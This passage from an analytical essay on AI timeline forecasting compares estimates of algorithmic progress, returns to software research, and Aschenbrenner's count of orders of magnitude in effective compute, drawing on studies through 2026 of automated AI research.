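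The new requirement is also the less well supported of the two changes, as Crox acknowledged. He considered anything from 1% to 10% of research tasks defensible, and the interviews and benchmark results he cited do not measure that share directly. The requirement also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. To express recent models in 2022 terms, Crox multiplied their physical compute by three per year. For Meta's Llama 3.1, this turned 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into about 5 × 10²⁶. With Cotra's 30-month halving time, the result would have been about eight times smaller, and a requirement based on it almost one OOM lower. A faster rate therefore brings the date closer by speeding up growth, but also delays it slightly by raising the requirement.

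Crox's treatment of r matters more for takeoff. He left r at 1.25, a value he thought Epoch's research supported, and matched the threefold yearly gain by assuming that research input grows 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He could instead have kept research input growing at 20% a year and raised r to 5.5. Both choices reproduce the past trend, but once AI takes over the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the last with Crox's choice and 43% less with the alternative.

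They also differ on what happens if investment slows. Growth of 2.4-fold a year increases research input 80-fold over five years. If developers cannot find that many researchers and chips, Crox's version predicts that algorithmic progress will slow sharply until AI can make up the shortfall. If r is 5.5, much smaller increases would sustain the trend. A halving time alone cannot show which is right, because it measures how quickly efficiency improved but not how much effort that took.

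### Later estimates of the returns to research

The direct evidence on r is weaker than the evidence on halving times. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed improvement and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch's researchers converted these gains into equivalent computing time and used the number of tests to measure research input. They estimated r at 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.15 does not rule out a value above 1.

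They also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of these results was statistically significant. They had effectively one data point for each field, an average rate of improvement over several years, so they gave more weight to Stockfish. Chess programming may be a poor guide to AI research, though. The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 is still far above the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists' methods give for the whole US economy.

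Even a precise estimate of r would not settle whether software progress can accelerate by itself. The number of automated researchers depends on the computation needed to run a model, but the vision data measure the computation needed to train one. Past researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If they needed that increase to find better algorithms, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips will achieve less than the historical r implies.

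Eth and Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave most weight to language models, for which Epoch estimated that the compute needed for training halved about every eight months. They thought this was too slow because it excluded improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. An informal analysis had found that the cost of running a model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, though this decline also reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, about six months, for both training and running models. They judged that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

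Two years earlier, Davidson had assumed 30 months for AGI. The new figure is five times as fast, but it describes existing language models and includes gains that the older studies were not designed to measure.

In an online comment, Davidson showed that r depends strongly on the choice of study. His estimate was 3 using Epoch's nine-month halving time for image classification, but about 1.7 using OpenAI's 16 months. He preferred the slower figure here because Epoch's method can give credit for algorithms that only work on more hardware than anyone had used before, which researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not discover. OpenAI's fixed performance threshold largely avoids this problem. He also adjusted his estimate downward because returns may diminish more steeply as software approaches its physical limits, which he estimated to be about ten orders of magnitude away.

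Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues relied less on efficiency studies in the AI Futures Model, which they released in December 2025. They estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. To forecast what happens afterwards, they focus on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In their model, progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Their median date for automated coding was three to five years later than in their previous model, mainly because they expected less help from AI before then.

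An error in the halving time changes the forecast date less in a model that extrapolates task length than in Cotra's or Davidson's. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling at a steady pace, and reaching the target would take five more years at that pace. If past algorithmic progress was faster than the modeller thought, effective compute will grow faster over those five years, but each doubling in task length must also have required more of it. The two corrections cancel as long as growth continues at its past rate. In Cotra's and Davidson's models, the compute requirement is based on the brain and doesn't change when the rate is corrected, so nothing offsets the error's effect on the date.

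## Aschenbrenner's 2024 count of orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a much simpler method than Cotra or Davidson. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and estimated that developers would add about as many again by the end of 2027. He called AGI by then "strikingly plausible", without estimating how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. By AGI he meant AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

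### The count

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling, counted separately | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner took both growth rates to be about 0.5 OOMs a year. He thought two more OOMs of physical compute were very likely by the end of 2027. He considered three plausible, but they would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more.

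His best guess of five OOMs is one more than these rates imply, since two rates of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to four OOMs over four years. The fifth could come from the $100 billion cluster, or from starting the count at GPT-4's release in March 2023, which makes the period nearly five years.

Unhobbling is Aschenbrenner's word for gains from post-training, tools and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps). He left it out of the total because he found it hard to express in OOMs, but he thought it mattered roughly as much as the other two. For example, human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times its size without that training. He expected a further large gain from letting models think for longer. Using millions of words of reasoning instead of hundreds would take four OOMs more computation per problem. Based on results from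 the board game Hex, he estimated that this might be worth three OOMs of training compute.

### Whether another jump is enough

The count supports AGI by 2027 only if a second jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is enough to reach AGI. Aschenbrenner argued for this by analogy. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and inferred that another such jump should produce something like an expert with a PhD. He admitted the comparison was imperfect.

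This is the weakest step in the argument. The count measures training inputs, so it can't show how far GPT-4 was from an automated researcher. Davidson thought the distance from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them could by itself be anywhere from one to eight OOMs.

Aschenbrenner also argued, without needing a precise target, that people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. He expected developers to cover more than ten OOMs in the 2020s and then slow down, because spending could not keep growing so fast, chips would already be specialised for AI, and most of the talented researchers would already work in the field. He concluded that the single most likely date for AGI was around the end of the decade. This argument is more convincing than the schoolchild analogy, but it supports a period of several years rather than 2027 in particular.

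He also warned that developers were running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), close to everything usable in a standard crawl of the internet. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. If they failed, extra effective compute would add much less capability.

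### Where the 0.5 came from

Aschenbrenner cited Erdil and Besiroglu for image classification and Ho and colleagues for language models, and read both as showing about 0.5 OOMs a year. The papers' central estimates convert to 0.40 and 0.45. Over four years, the rounding adds 0.4 or 0.2 OOMs, which is small compared with his estimated total of three to six.

His range for algorithms, one to three OOMs over four years, is also close to the language study's estimate. The 95% interval that Ho and colleagues first published is equivalent to 1.0 to 3.2 OOMs over the same period. Unlike Cotra and Davidson, he applied the measured rate to future frontier models without reducing it.

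Aschenbrenner supported the trend with evidence from prices. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3. From this he roughly estimated that better algorithms accounted for half the growth in effective compute between the two models. He also estimated that the cost of scoring 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. That estimate combines a 20-fold fall with a later 30-fold fall, which multiply to 600. Both falls are in the cost of running a model, which, as he noted, may not track the cost of training one.

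The table shows how his results change with the halving time. The last column applies to his claim about automated research, discussed below.

| Halving time | Algorithmic gain in four years | Total with 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute | Gain in one year at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.5 OOMs | 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
| 16 months | 0.9 OOMs | 2.9 to 3.9 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
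| 9 months | 1.6 OOMs | 3.6 to 4.6 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs |
| 8 months | 1.8 OOMs | 3.8 to 4.8 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| 7.2 months (Aschenbrenner's 0.5) | 2.0 OOMs | 4 to 5 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

Using OpenAI's halving time of 16 months would lower the four-year total by 1.1 OOMs, and using Cotra's 30 months would lower it by 1.5. Both reductions are smaller than the uncertainty about how many OOMs AGI requires.

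### A decade of progress in a year

The rate matters more in the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner expected developers to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company. He argued that this million-fold increase in effort could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast. Ten years of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year would then take one year. That gain of five OOMs would be another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

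Aschenbrenner multiplies the annual rate of efficiency gains by ten for the year of automated research, which also multiplies any error in the rate by ten. The difference between 0.5 OOMs a year and OpenAI's rate adds up to about one OOM over four years, but to nearly three in the year of automated research alone. At a 30-month halving time, that year yields 1.2 OOMs, about a quarter of the five he expected.

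The factor of ten is a judgement. Aschenbrenner considered limited compute for experiments the most important obstacle, because the automated researchers would have no more of it than people had. He thought they could use it ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models, he argued, and by then the training cluster could complete 100,000 runs of GPT-4's size in a year. They could also predict many results without running the experiment. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

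Aschenbrenner credited perhaps the most compelling counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress at the frontier, and he argued that this is because academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of the academics had worked on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

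Aschenbrenner used the figure of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year again when he discussed ideas getting harder to find. At that rate, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years, and he guessed that research effort at a leading company had grown at most tenfold over the same period. In Davidson's terms, those figures put r at 2 or more, above the threshold of 1 beyond which progress can keep accelerating on its own.

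This argument can fail if algorithms improve more slowly. With OpenAI's doubling time of 16 months, algorithms improve eightfold in four years. If that took ten times the effort, r is 0.9 and progress would gradually slow. With a doubling time of 30 months, the same increase in effort yields only a threefold gain, and r is about 0.5.

Aschenbrenner also argued that even if progress eventually faded, a million-fold increase in researchers could produce many OOMs first. This argument depends less on the rate. On the figures just used, each tenfold increase in effort brings 0.9 OOMs at a 16-month halving time, so a million-fold increase would bring about five OOMs. That assumes there is enough compute for the experiments, which is the point in dispute.

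The historical rate may also overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, since some methods help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreed that this weakens the case for explosive progress. He thought the effect was small if companies measure their algorithms every few months, as he guessed they do, because training runs grow little in that time. But Aschenbrenner's 0.5 comes from studies that span about a decade, during which training runs grew enormously, so Davidson's argument for a small effect doesn't apply to it.

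### Criticism and a one-year check

Some critics objected to the OOM as a unit. They conceded that physical compute is measurable, but said the essay's totals combine it with estimated efficiency gains and sometimes unhobbling, so it is unclear what the totals measure. Aschenbrenner's defenders replied that researchers can measure efficiency gains too, which answers the objection for the three-to-six OOM range, since that range excludes unhobbling. Critics also said that he gave no reason to think more effective compute would produce general intelligence, which is also the problem with the schoolchild analogy.

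A retrospective that used public data up to June 2025 found Aschenbrenner's growth rates roughly on track. Training compute for xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 OOMs above his trend line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below it. The retrospective's estimate for algorithmic progress was 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, based on multiplying the published compute savings from better optimisers, mixture of experts and better data.

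That calculation is weak evidence for the figure of 0.5 OOMs a year. It spreads the savings over the 15 months after GPT-4, although 27 months had passed by June 2025. Over 27 months, the same savings come to about 0.25 to 0.46 OOMs a year. Developers also often fail to reproduce the savings that the inventors of new optimisers report.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a partly AI-written assessment from mid-2026, graded eight of the essay's main predictions. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fall behind, has little to do with the count of orders of magnitude.

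### Estimates of the rate since December 2025

The sixfold yearly gain reported in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* equals 0.78 OOMs a year, or 3.1 OOMs over four years. That is just above the top of Aschenbrenner's range for algorithms, but the sixfold figure covers more than he included in that range.

To compare models that had taken different tests, the researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

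> score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scores come from finished models, including reasoning models set to think for a long time. Much of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling therefore raises C and is counted as a saving in training compute. It is fairer to compare the sixfold rate with his 0.5 OOMs a year plus a similar amount for unhobbling, or about one OOM a year in total. The sixfold rate is somewhat lower.

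Another estimate from December 2025 is ten times as high, with the compute needed to match an existing capability falling about 60-fold, or 1.8 OOMs, a year. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer who wants to match last year's best model knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. None of this shows how to build a model better than any that exists, so replacing the count's 0.5 with 1.8 would greatly exaggerate progress towards AGI.

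Patel and Han (2026) report a much lower figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each year's best public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 0.27 OOMs a year.

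| Estimate | OOMs per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 0.27 | public methods and data, in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 | training of base models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.78 | finished models, including post-training |
| Catch-up estimate | 1.8 | matching a capability that already exists |

Patel and Han warned that their result may not carry over to large models. Filtering data probably helps small models most, while many design changes matter because they make large training runs possible. Their figure of 0.27 may therefore be too low for frontier models. The importance of data still makes Aschenbrenner's worry about running out of text more serious, because developers can improve their selection from a fixed collection only up to a point.

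### Compute and pretraining loss

Aschenbrenner expected physical compute and algorithms to contribute about equally. At Anthropic, algorithms seem to have contributed more. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier.

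Aschenbrenner estimated GPT-4's training compute at 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these models were at most 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs above it. At 0.5 OOMs of growth a year, a model from mid-2026 would have been about 1.6 OOMs above GPT-4. Kaplan added that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude models. Studies that rely on such estimates may credit compute with gains that came from algorithms, and so understate the rate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that compute is the main obstacle to automated research.

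Evidence from OpenAI is harder to fit into the count. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text before any post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

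Larger training runs also lower the loss, so algorithms did not necessarily improve seven times as fast. The pseudonymous *gw's Shortform* (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, measures of overall capability show no such break in trend.

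The slow period is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's count than the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Aschenbrenner's rates imply that effective compute grew by nearly three OOMs over that time, which should have lowered the loss noticeably. OpenAI may have used better algorithms to make its models cheaper rather than to lower the loss. The measurement is also uncertain because the test set was small and the models divide text into tokens differently.

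Capabilities still rose during those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a given pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models overall. Unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner left out of his total, therefore accounts for a large part of recent progress.

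### Early evidence on automated research

Aschenbrenner expected the tenfold speed-up to arrive gradually. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up research work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by more than three times a year later, and by ten times in 2028 or 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allows a first check of this timeline. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before that, and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

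Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Training compute also contributes to overall progress, so doubling the total requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She assumed that the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

> pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

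With compute unchanged, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas that have since become harder to find, she arrived at roughly ten times. By the same formula, Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would need 100 times the labour, plus more as ideas became harder to find. He assumed a million times the labour, so his tenfold speed-up looks cautious if the formula still holds with so many researchers. The formula may not hold at that scale, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for missing experiments without limit.

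AI's share of the speed-up is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting this compute lowers AI's share from METR's 80% to less than half. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would get no extra compute, so they may be able to achieve less than Anthropic's experience suggests.

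Nostalgebraist, who had earlier criticised Cotra's model, offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's data fit the first part of this account. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' progress to April 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much of the research.
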